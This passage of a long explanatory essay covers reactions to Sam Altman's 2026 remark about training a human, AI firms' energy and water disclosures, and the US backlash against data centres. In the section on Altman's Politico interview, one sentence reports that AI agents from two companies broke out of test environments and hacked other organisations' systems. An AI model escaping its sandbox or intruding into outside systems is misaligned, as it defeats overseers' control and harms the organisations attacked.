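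Fear of being replaced can't be the whole explanation, because the Patel interview also gave people plenty of reason to fear it. Amodei said he expected demand for software engineers to eventually fall by 90%. Patel said that hiring a human was "so much more of a hassle" than bringing in an AI, and that the world pays people more than $50 trillion in wages "because they're useful". Patel's remarks come much closer to putting a price on people than anything Altman said about food.

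Altman's audience was different, though. People who listen to a long technical podcast are used to this sort of talk. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, mentions the analogy only in passing, as an interesting puzzle that Amodei thinks probably doesn't matter. Altman spoke at a newspaper's event, in sentences short enough for a clip, and most people who saw the clip hadn't chosen to listen to a long discussion of AI. Patel's line about hiring might have been received nearly as badly if someone had cut it into a ten-second video.

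Chris Olah of Anthropic linked people and machines even more closely when he said at the Vatican on 25 May that AI models are "grown" on "an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech", and that "they are made from us, from our words" (Olah, 2026). Wong would probably dislike this too, since it makes chatbots sound like our descendants. But Olah was describing what much the same ancestors Altman had mentioned left behind. Altman also credited them with science, but he mentioned them to show how much energy it takes to make a person.

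## How AI companies report and defend their energy and water use

Altman had given a figure for ChatGPT's energy use eight months before his remark about training a human. Google and the French company Mistral also published figures in summer 2025, and explained them far better. In early 2026 several AI companies, including OpenAI, promised that their data centres wouldn't push up local electricity bills. By August 2026 OpenAI still hadn't disclosed its emissions or published a sustainability report.

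### The figures of summer 2025

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of 10 June 2025 about the approach of superintelligence, Altman wrote that the average query used 0.34 Wh of energy, "about what an oven would use in a little over one second", and 0.000085 gallons of water, about a third of a millilitre. He had just predicted that the cost of intelligence would fall close to the cost of electricity, and he gave the figures in brackets because, he said, people were often curious how much energy a query used.

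Altman gave no method for either figure. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the 0.34 Wh can't be compared with other estimates because he didn't explain what it covered. It could cover the AI chips alone, or also the computers around them, the cooling and the machines kept idle in case demand surges. The criticism came from a competitor, but it is fair. Two groups that measured the same open model, Llama 3.1, got results that differed by a factor of six because they had counted different things.

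Altman's two numbers together imply a little under a litre of water per kilowatt-hour. Google's data centres, which often use water for cooling, consume about 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, mostly by evaporation. It is hard to be sure without knowing how Altman calculated his numbers, but if he was counting cooling water, the data centres behind ChatGPT were probably still evaporating a good deal of it in mid-2025. That would not fit well with his statement in New Delhi that "we" no longer did.

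Six weeks later, Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) took a much broader view, announcing a life-cycle analysis, which adds up a product's effects from the manufacture of its parts onwards. Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. A 400-token reply from its chatbot, Le Chat, emitted 1.14 grams of CO2e and consumed 45 millilitres of water. Training the Mistral Large 2 model and running it for 18 months emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2e, equal to about 18 billion such replies, and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water.

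Mistral gave no figure in watt-hours, so its study can't be used to check Altman's figure of 0.34. The company called the results a first approximation, partly because nobody had yet published a reliable inventory of what goes into making the chips.

In a Google paper published in August, Elsworth and colleagues measured the power drawn by the machines that serve Gemini, Google's chatbot, and divided the energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh of that, and the processors and memory around them for 0.06 Wh. Idle machines and overheads such as cooling added about 0.02 Wh each. Google could have published a much more flattering figure, 0.10 Wh, by counting only the AI chips in its most efficient data centres.

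| | Altman, June 2025 | Mistral AI, July 2025 | Elsworth and colleagues, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | "Average query" to ChatGPT | 400-token reply from Le Chat | Median text prompt to Gemini |
| Energy | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.24 Wh |
| Water | 0.3 mL | 45 mL | 0.26 mL |
| Emissions | Not given | 1.14 g CO2e | 0.03 g CO2e |
| Training | Not mentioned | Included in a separate total | Left out |

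### What Google's critics said was missing

Shaolei Ren criticised Google despite the extra detail. "They're just hiding the critical information," he told The Verge, according to PC Gamer. His main complaint was that Google left out the water used by power plants, then compared its figure of 0.26 millilitres with his estimate of up to 50 millilitres, which includes that water.

Masley replied in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI* that the missing water was also a very small amount. He cited an average of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour for power plants, which adds about 1.1 millilitres to a Gemini prompt. Ren was right that Google had left out most of the water, but the total is still small, at roughly 1.3 millilitres, or about a quarter of a teaspoon.

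Ren and another researcher, Alex de Vries-Gao, also objected to the carbon figure. Google used market-based accounting, which lets a company subtract the clean electricity it has paid for, even if its data centres draw power from a grid that burns gas and coal. The paper puts the 2024 emissions rate at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour before Google's purchases and 94 after them. At the higher rate, the prompt's emissions rise from 0.03 grams to about 0.09. Mistral, which didn't subtract such purchases, reported about 12 times the higher figure for one reply, though it measured a different model and included a longer chain of suppliers.

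Google had compared the energy used by a median prompt with watching television for less than nine seconds. The Decoder, an AI news site, called this "classic PR", since nobody watches television for nine seconds and almost nobody sends just one prompt. Joshi, in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, argued that because the industry had disclosed nothing before, a company could now choose what to reveal and win praise for it. That seems a little harsh on Google's paper, which stated its exclusions openly. But both writers noticed that Google published the energy used by one typical prompt, when the concern was the energy used by all prompts together.

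### What a typical query leaves out

The median energy per prompt is a poor basis for estimating total energy use. If nine prompts use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth uses 10 Wh, the median is 0.2 Wh. Multiplying that by ten gives 2 Wh, but the total is 11.8 Wh.

Google's median is the average energy per prompt of the model that handled the middle prompt, rather than the energy of that prompt itself. To find it, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They preferred this to an overall average because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so an overall average would misrepresent what a typical user does. The median is a sensible choice for someone judging their own use of Gemini, but it leaves out the energy-intensive prompts that matter most to a power company.

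Altman described his figure as an "average". If he meant the mean across all ChatGPT use, anyone who knew the number of queries could multiply the two to get the total, so his figure would be more useful than Google's for that calculation. He didn't say whether he meant this, or whether he was including images and long reasoning.

Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) noted that Google's analysis didn't cover images or video, which can make a large difference to energy use. Brookings' *As energy demands for AI increase, so should company transparency* cites a test by MIT Technology Review in which an AI model used about 3.4 million joules (944 Wh) to make a five-second video, nearly as much as 4,000 median Gemini prompts. Newer text models may also use more energy than older ones. Fast Company Middle East mentions an outside estimate of up to 40 Wh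 for a prompt to GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after Altman's post. That estimate was made without internal data, so it deserves much less trust than Google's measurement, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that would correct it.

For a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT, leaving growth out of per-prompt figures matters more than leaving out training. Google's energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. But according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), the company's total electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, after a 27% rise the year before. Its water use rose by 34%, to 10.9 billion gallons, and its emissions rose by 18%, the largest increase it has reported. Most of the extra emissions came from manufacturing chips and servers.

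Those totals cover all of Google's business, including search and YouTube, so Gemini is responsible for only part of the increase. But people know that efficiency hasn't kept up with growth because Google publishes the totals every year.

### A study of typical-query figures

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, tried to estimate how far wrong Australian universities could go by relying on a typical figure for energy per query. Universities buy AI as a service and the companies don't tell them how much electricity it uses, so Garland and Heneghan couldn't measure the energy directly. Instead, they built a computer model that estimates the energy of a request from the length of the prompt and the answer, the design of the AI model and the chips it runs on.

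They used four designs based on published open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, and simulated six kinds of request, from general chat to deep problem-solving. To test the part of their model that predicts chip speed, they compared its predictions with 13 published measurements that they hadn't used to tune it. Twelve of the predictions were within a factor of two of the measurements.

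The median request used 0.297 Wh, close to the figures from Altman and Google. The mean was 0.797 Wh, because a few requests used far more than the rest. General chat requests averaged 0.26 Wh, and deep problem-solving requests averaged about 5.5 Wh. The most demanding tenth of requests used 58% of the electricity.

Garland and Heneghan imagined a university with 20,000 students, where students and staff send about 17 million messages a year. Multiplying those messages by the median energy per message gives about 5 megawatt-hours. Their full calculation gives 17.3 megawatt-hours, or 3.4 times as much. Most of the gap comes from demanding requests, and some comes from agents and other software that call the AI model again without anyone typing a prompt.

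In the 2030 scenario, agents use 78% of the electricity, up from 8%, and the university's total reaches 287 megawatt-hours. The simple multiplication then gives a figure about 15 times too low. Multiplying the mean by the total number of calls, including the ones nobody sees, still captures only 39% of the total, because agents' calls involve much more text than ordinary ones.

These results depend on guesses about how people use AI. Garland and Heneghan chose the mix of requests themselves, and their estimates for the present-day university range from 3.1 to 47.1 megawatt-hours. The 2030 total also assumes that AI becomes no more efficient. An eightfold improvement would cut it to about 36 megawatt-hours, twice today's level. The typical figure would fall by the same factor, so an estimate based on it would still be off by a factor of 15.

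The study partly supports both Altman and his critics. A typical figure can be off by a factor of three or more, but the corrected total is still small, at less than a kilowatt-hour per student a year. The entire university's 17.3 megawatt-hours is about the energy in the food one person eats in twenty years.

### Promises about bills and water

In January 2026, a month before the remark, OpenAI promised communities that it would pay its own way so that its operations "don't increase your electricity prices", according to The Verge's *OpenAI says its data centers will pay for their own energy*. The company was vague about how it would do this, but mentioned securing its own power supplies or paying for upgrades to the local grid. It also promised to keep water use low at Stargate, its programme of giant data centres. Microsoft and Anthropic made promises to communities in early 2026 too.

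This approach suits people who live near data centres better than a per-query figure, because they want to know what will happen to their bills and water, not whether a chatbot uses less energy than a person to write a page. But a company can keep a promise about bills while its energy use grows tenfold, as long as it pays for the power.

It can also keep the promise by burning gas on its own site. SpaceX runs its Colossus data centres near Memphis on gas turbines, some of which lack clean-air permits, according to Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*. Anthropic pays billions of dollars to use computers there. Its spokesperson told Raimonde and Maxwell that the company was talking to residents and officials in the city. Turbines like these might not raise household bills, but they still expose neighbours to exhaust.

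It is too early to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise, and it may remain hard to tell. Electricity bills also change with fuel prices and the weather, so a company can nearly always blame a rise on something else. To check, a town would need to know how much power the data centre uses and who paid for each new line and substation. OpenAI has already used the promise to defend itself on a different issue. When Raimonde and Maxwell were reporting on the company's undisclosed emissions, its spokesperson pointed to the Stargate commitments.

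### What the law requires and what OpenAI has published

No US federal rule required OpenAI to publish its energy or water use when Altman spoke in New Delhi, and none does now. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had planned to make companies disclose their emissions but has moved to scrap those rules.

The main change since February is in California, where a state law, SB 253, applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. From November 2026, they have to report their worldwide emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2). Reporting on emissions from suppliers (Scope 3) should follow in 2027.

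The categories matter because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from other companies. Raimonde and Maxwell point out that both could count the emissions from rented data centres as Scope 3, and so delay reporting most of them until 2027. The requirement also covers only emissions, so a company could comply in full without revealing how much water it uses or how much energy a query uses.

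The European Union asks for more detail, but much of it never reaches the public. By the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder, the EU's AI Act already required companies that make general-purpose models to document their energy use. Companies have to keep these technical records but don't have to publish them, so Altman's critics had nothing to quote. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Sam Altman says AI developers have fumbled at communicating the technology's benefits* that data centres in Europe also have to file energy data. A separate directive on sustainability reporting would make the big AI companies report all their emissions by 2029, but the EU has already delayed and narrowed it.

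Altman's 0.34 Wh seems to be the only figure of its kind that OpenAI has released. On 12 August 2026, Raimonde and Maxwell reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no emissions, set no net-zero targets and published no sustainability reports. In a 2026 study, Garland and Heneghan cite the June 2025 blog post as OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI told reporters in August that it was working with its data-centre partners to prepare for California's November deadline, and it had advertised for a head of environmental and social reporting.

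Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all report their emissions, but OpenAI and Anthropic grew large when American investors had mostly stopped asking companies for such information. Funds with an environmental or social theme took in about $485 billion in 2021 and lost $82 billion in 2025. In June 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the industry that it was "time to come clean" about its energy, water and land use.

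### Whether figures would have served Altman better

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, Klesel and Messer (2026) tested what people do when they are shown information about an AI service's energy use. They asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two fictional AI models and then use the one they chose. Everyone saw that one model had five stars for performance and the other had three. About half also saw an energy label from A to G, like the one on European fridges, on which the five-star model scored F and the three-star model scored B. Both models were actually GPT-4o mini.

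Only 4.7% of people chose the weaker model without the label, compared with 39.3% with it. The paper reports a test statistic of 269.63, but these numbers give about 65. Either value makes chance a very unlikely explanation. The label had a stronger effect on people who cared more about the environment.

Participants who chose the efficient model were less satisfied with it (a median score of 5.33, compared with 6.00) and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, because everyone was actually using the same model. They may be right, but participants picked their own model, and those who chose the efficient one may already have been harder to please.

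The experiment has limited relevance to Altman's case because Klesel and Messer measured which model people chose, not what they thought of the company behind it. It suggests that people pay attention to energy information when they can act on it. But participants moved away from the model that used more energy, which gives a company like OpenAI a reason to be wary of such labels. The label also worked by comparing two products. On its own, 0.34 Wh means very little to most people, which is presumably why Altman used an oven as a comparison in 2025 and a human being in 2026.

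Google's experience is probably a better guide. It published a detailed figure and its method, and experts still accused it of hiding things. But they were complaining about power-plant water and carbon accounting, which Google could have addressed with more data. Data would not have satisfied most of the people Altman offended, because they objected to the way he talked about human beings.

Altman had already published a figure on his blog, 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. It was a good answer to Goenka's question about iPhone charges, and citing it would probably have spared him most of the ridicule. It wouldn't have satisfied people worried about AI's total energy use. To answer them, he would have needed OpenAI's total, which the company doesn't publish.

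## What Altman and the public said about AI and data centres from March to December 2026

Between March and November 2026 Altman repeatedly said that Americans disliked AI and that the industry had explained itself badly. He did not withdraw, explain or repeat his remark about training a human in any statement that reporters quoted. On 3 November voters sided against data centres in almost every local ballot on them, but nothing connects those votes to his remark in New Delhi.

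### OpenAI's silence about the remark

OpenAI did not answer when Wong asked about the remark for The Atlantic, and the press does not seem to have reported any later comment from the company. Altman gives many interviews, so he may have mentioned it in one that got little coverage.

On Friday 27 February, a week after the remark, OpenAI announced a deal with the US Defense Department, which had just clashed with Anthropic. By the evening of Monday 2 March, Altman had conceded on X that the rush to make the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026) reported that he wanted to add terms ruling out domestic surveillance of Americans and the use of OpenAI's services by intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company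 was already amending the contract.

Altman could offer a remedy along with his admission about the contract, because a company can change a contract's clauses. In New Delhi he could only amend his words. He had also made the same argument to Forbes India, so he probably thought it was sound. If he felt misunderstood, he still had a reason to explain himself, but he apparently didn't do that either. Perhaps he thought an explanation would only keep the clip in circulation, but that is a guess.

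In March, Altman acknowledged at an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock that AI was not popular in the United States, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼承认民众讨厌数据中心* (2026).

### The April post

Early on 10 April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened the people inside, according to the criminal complaint. Police arrested a 20-year-old. He had recently written that AI would "lead to human extinction", according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026), which cited the San Francisco Chronicle. A few days earlier someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre project, and left a note reading "no data centers".

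Altman published a blog post that afternoon, under a photograph of his husband and baby. He was also responding to a New Yorker investigation, published the same week, of his time as chief executive. "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified," he wrote, because society was going through perhaps its largest change ever. Fortune (2026) reported that he called for new policies to help people through "a difficult economic transition", and Business Today (2026) quoted his warning that power over AI "cannot be too concentrated". He ended by asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

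The fears he called justified were about safety, jobs and power. None of the passages these outlets quoted concerns electricity or water, or refers to the February interview.

*Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column in the technology newsletter Platformer, objected that Altman and his fellow chief executives had themselves made the debate more heated. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, cited examples of Altman's alarming language from as far back as 2015, when Altman wrote in a blog post that evolution would continue and that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away". That sentence is much bleaker than anything he said in New Delhi. The columnist didn't bring up the hundred billion ancestors, although Altman had mentioned them only seven weeks earlier.

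The columnist bases most of the argument on OpenAI's actions. The company had lobbied against a Californian safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in Europe, and had backed an Illinois bill that would limit its liability for serious harm. If the columnist is right that these actions infuriate people, Altman could still be unpopular even if he chose his words perfectly.

Later that month, OpenAI published a statement of principles that included "universal prosperity". Sherwood News highlighted Altman's explanation that the company does "weird" things, such as building massive data centres, to bring about that prosperity. This defence was more conventional than his February one. He justified the data centres by their expected benefits to people, without mentioning how much people themselves consume.

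### "People hate data centers"

In July, according to 凤凰网, Altman told an interviewer that he completely understood, emotionally, why people didn't want a data centre near their homes. He compared it to a nuclear power station, which he said he knew was very safe but would rather not live next to. The answer was disarming but slightly awkward, because he had called in New Delhi for a quick move to nuclear power.

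Altman gave his fullest account of the backlash in a podcast with David Senra, released on 23 August. He said people building AI had gone around saying that "there's a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world" and that they would race ahead anyway, or that half of all jobs were about to disappear. He said the industry had "not done a very good job" of explaining the benefits, but he also called some scepticism of rapid change "probably a good feature of human society" (Washington Examiner, *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’*, 2026).

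Altman was partly describing himself, since he had signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He blamed the trouble on frightening people. The failings he listed in the published extracts did not include describing people in terms used for machines, which had offended many in February.

Headlines again exaggerated Altman's words. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* made it sound as if he had lost faith in the technology. He said he had been wrong about the speed of change, having expected GPT-4 to disrupt the software business much sooner than it did. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) focused on another part of the conversation, in which he said the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future".

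Three days later TIME published its interview with Altman. "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," he said. He recalled that every city had wanted one a few years earlier, and thought companies could solve the problem by building where fewer people live, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it* (2026).

Building data centres far from homes would help with noise and residents' views. It would do much less about electricity bills, because distant homes and data centres can share the same grid. Thinly populated places can also be short of water.

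Altman also complained to TIME about being caricatured as a "YOLO CEO" ("you only live once") who didn't care about AI safety and only wanted revenue to rise. The complaint was not about the clip, in which many people had seen a man who thought of children in terms of the energy they use.

OpenAI kept building. It expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and its head of computing, Sachin Katti, told TIME that "if anything, we should have bought a lot more". *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) listed nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity for Stargate as of September 2025, then more than 1 in Michigan, 3.2 in Georgia and about 8 in Ohio. Together, these come to roughly 19 gigawatts, which would use about 168 terawatt-hours a year at full capacity, or 40% of what all the world's data centres used in 2024. OpenAI may never build all of it, the figures don't all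 measure quite the same thing, and no data centre runs at full capacity all year. Altman had called total energy use a fair worry in February, but he didn't address it when he expressed sympathy for the neighbours in August.

On 3 September Altman told Bloomberg Television that the industry had done "a terrible job" of communicating AI's benefits. "I think we have done a bad job ourselves," he added, "maybe better than some others, worse than some others." Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits* also reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March. Constantin pointed out that in Europe a shortage of grid capacity was holding up more projects than hostility was. Denmark, where peak demand is 7 gigawatts, had about 60 gigawatts of projects waiting for a grid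 connection.

### "Some bad things"

Altman caused another row with an interview on Politico's podcast Decoded, published on 4 October. He said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people "having the agency". He wouldn't give up those benefits for a guarantee of no misuse, scams or major hacks, he said, because he expected people to do "orders of magnitude more" good with the technology.

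Altman was explaining why OpenAI favoured lighter regulation than Anthropic did. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (Stanciuc, 2026) also presented the interview mainly as a disagreement between the two companies. The timing was poor, because AI agents from both companies had recently broken out of test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems.

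Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reported "horror" among critics. Futurism, which had put the word "wasteful" next to Altman's name in a February headline, now ran one attributing to him the claim that the world would have to "suffer for the glories of AI". The article itself, Tangermann's *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (2026), quoted him at more length and was less dramatic, though it accused him of throwing humanity under the bus. Sunil's *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (2026) noted that Altman did not think society should accept catastrophic risks or a loss of control over AI, which the angrier headlines left out.

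Nearly everyone accepts some harm from useful technologies such as cars. The objection is about who decides, since people who lose money to an AI-assisted scam haven't agreed to lose it so that others can have better software. The October statement was in one respect harsher than the February remark, because Altman was now openly weighing harm to people against benefits. That is much closer to the taboo trade-offs Fiske and Tetlock described than a comparison of two amounts of energy is.

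Again the published extracts contain nothing about electricity or water, and nothing about what it takes to train a human.

### How the remark lived on

The remark continued to circulate, mostly as a quotation. On 15 July, almost five months after the interview, TechRadar ran it as the quote of the day without any news to go with it, in an opinion piece that linked it to AI's "massively expanding energy footprint".

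Reporters covering the backlash made less use of the remark. Osmonbekov's article is about Altman, data centres and public anger over electricity, but she didn't mention the remark, though it would have fitted almost anywhere. The Indian outlet ThePrint also left it out when writing about Altman's image six months after he spoke in New Delhi. They had newer and blunter material, such as "People hate data centers", which needs no explanation. A reporter who quotes the line about training a human needs a paragraph to explain Altman's comparison.

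The October row suggests that critics didn't need the February remark either. Altman kept making new remarks, and critics could use each one to make the same complaint, that he treats other people's losses as acceptable.

### What the polls found

A Gallup poll released in May found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. The Pew Research Center found that Americans were much more likely to call data centres bad than good for home energy costs, the environment and the quality of life nearby. Among people who had heard a lot about data centres, 67% thought they were mostly bad for household energy costs. In a Fox News poll, most registered voters were opposed, including 60% of Republicans and 53% of those who identified with President Trump's MAGA movement, although Trump champions data centres.

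All these figures come from Osmonbekov, who doesn't give the wording of the questions or the number of people asked. People may well answer differently about a data centre "in your area" than about data centres in general, so the gap between Gallup's 70% and Fox's 60% of Republicans doesn't mean much. The agreement between three separate pollsters, one of them working for a conservative broadcaster, is better evidence.

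Osmonbekov also reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, and takes this as a sign that the outrage has gone national. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all Americans live near one. If that is also about 8%, living near a data centre makes no difference to opinion. But with so few opponents living nearby, most are not complaining about noise in their own homes.

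Public opinion of AI itself was also poor. Platformer cited a survey in which AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue. A majority of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly and that superintelligence would be mostly harmful.

By July, local officials in 38 states had proposed more than 120 moratoriums on data centre construction. In August Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed new requirements on energy costs and the environment. In Texas, where OpenAI has its largest working site, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to examine data centres before they could join the state's grid. The grid's operator had received requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times the state's record demand. Developers often request more connections than they mean to use, so the real demand is probably far lower.

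### The ballots of 3 November

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on the day of the midterm elections, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *OpenAI boss Altman acknowledges public anger over data centres* (Kitson, 2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by TechCentral.ie, similarly reports that voters approved around 40 new restrictions and bans.

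The result was lopsided, but the vote was local. A town usually votes on data centres because somebody wants to build one there and residents have already organised against it. Gallup's figure suggests that many other towns would have voted the same way, though perhaps by smaller margins.

Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Tangermann had listed much the same reasons at the end of August in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (2026), along with the complaint that data centres benefit only a few wealthy people.

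Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) noted that OpenAI had published a new "National Community Compact" by 5 November. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman drew a historical comparison with sugar beet factories when he spoke to The Wall Street Journal. Meta executive Dina Powell McCormick called data centre workers heroes. Shultz (2026), in *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy*, thought both were condescending.

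Altman responded on 16 November at a conference in Menlo Park, California. He said the way companies were building data centres and dealing with communities was "not working for people". He said he had "a lot of sympathy" for anyone who didn't want one nearby, but added that "we have a giant country". Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology companies, estimated that a tenth of the 800 to 1,000 data centres planned in the United States would never go ahead.

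Altman thought the votes were about more than data centres, which he said were "easy to point to" because they were a physical form of "this broader thing". He called it "a terrible sales pitch" to tell people that AI would cure cancer and make products cheaper, but that they would lose "all agency and control and voice". This was the closest he came all year to addressing the complaint behind the anger in February, which was also about whether people like him think everyone else has a say. He didn't make that connection himself in the remarks Kitson reported.

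### Whether the remark affected the votes

No poll or exit survey in the coverage asked people about the remark, and opponents' stated reasons for opposing data centres don't include anything Altman said. Someone in Ohio or Georgia who is worried about their electricity bill has a reason to vote against a data centre whether or not they have seen the clip of him in New Delhi.

Platformer argued that AI executives had helped to create the public's dislike of AI by the way they talked about it, and Altman said something similar to Senra. If they are right, his February remark could have contributed a little, as one of many statements that made people less willing to trust his company. But both were referring to predictions about extinction and unemployment, which executives had been making for years and which reached far more people than the remark did. A pollster could have detected such a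 small effect only by asking the same people the same question before and after 20 February and finding out which of them had seen the clip.

The timing is also evidence against any large effect. Environmental groups had written to Congress about data centres two months before Altman's interview with Goenka. Local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the quarter when the interview took place, but more than half of that quarter had already passed by then.
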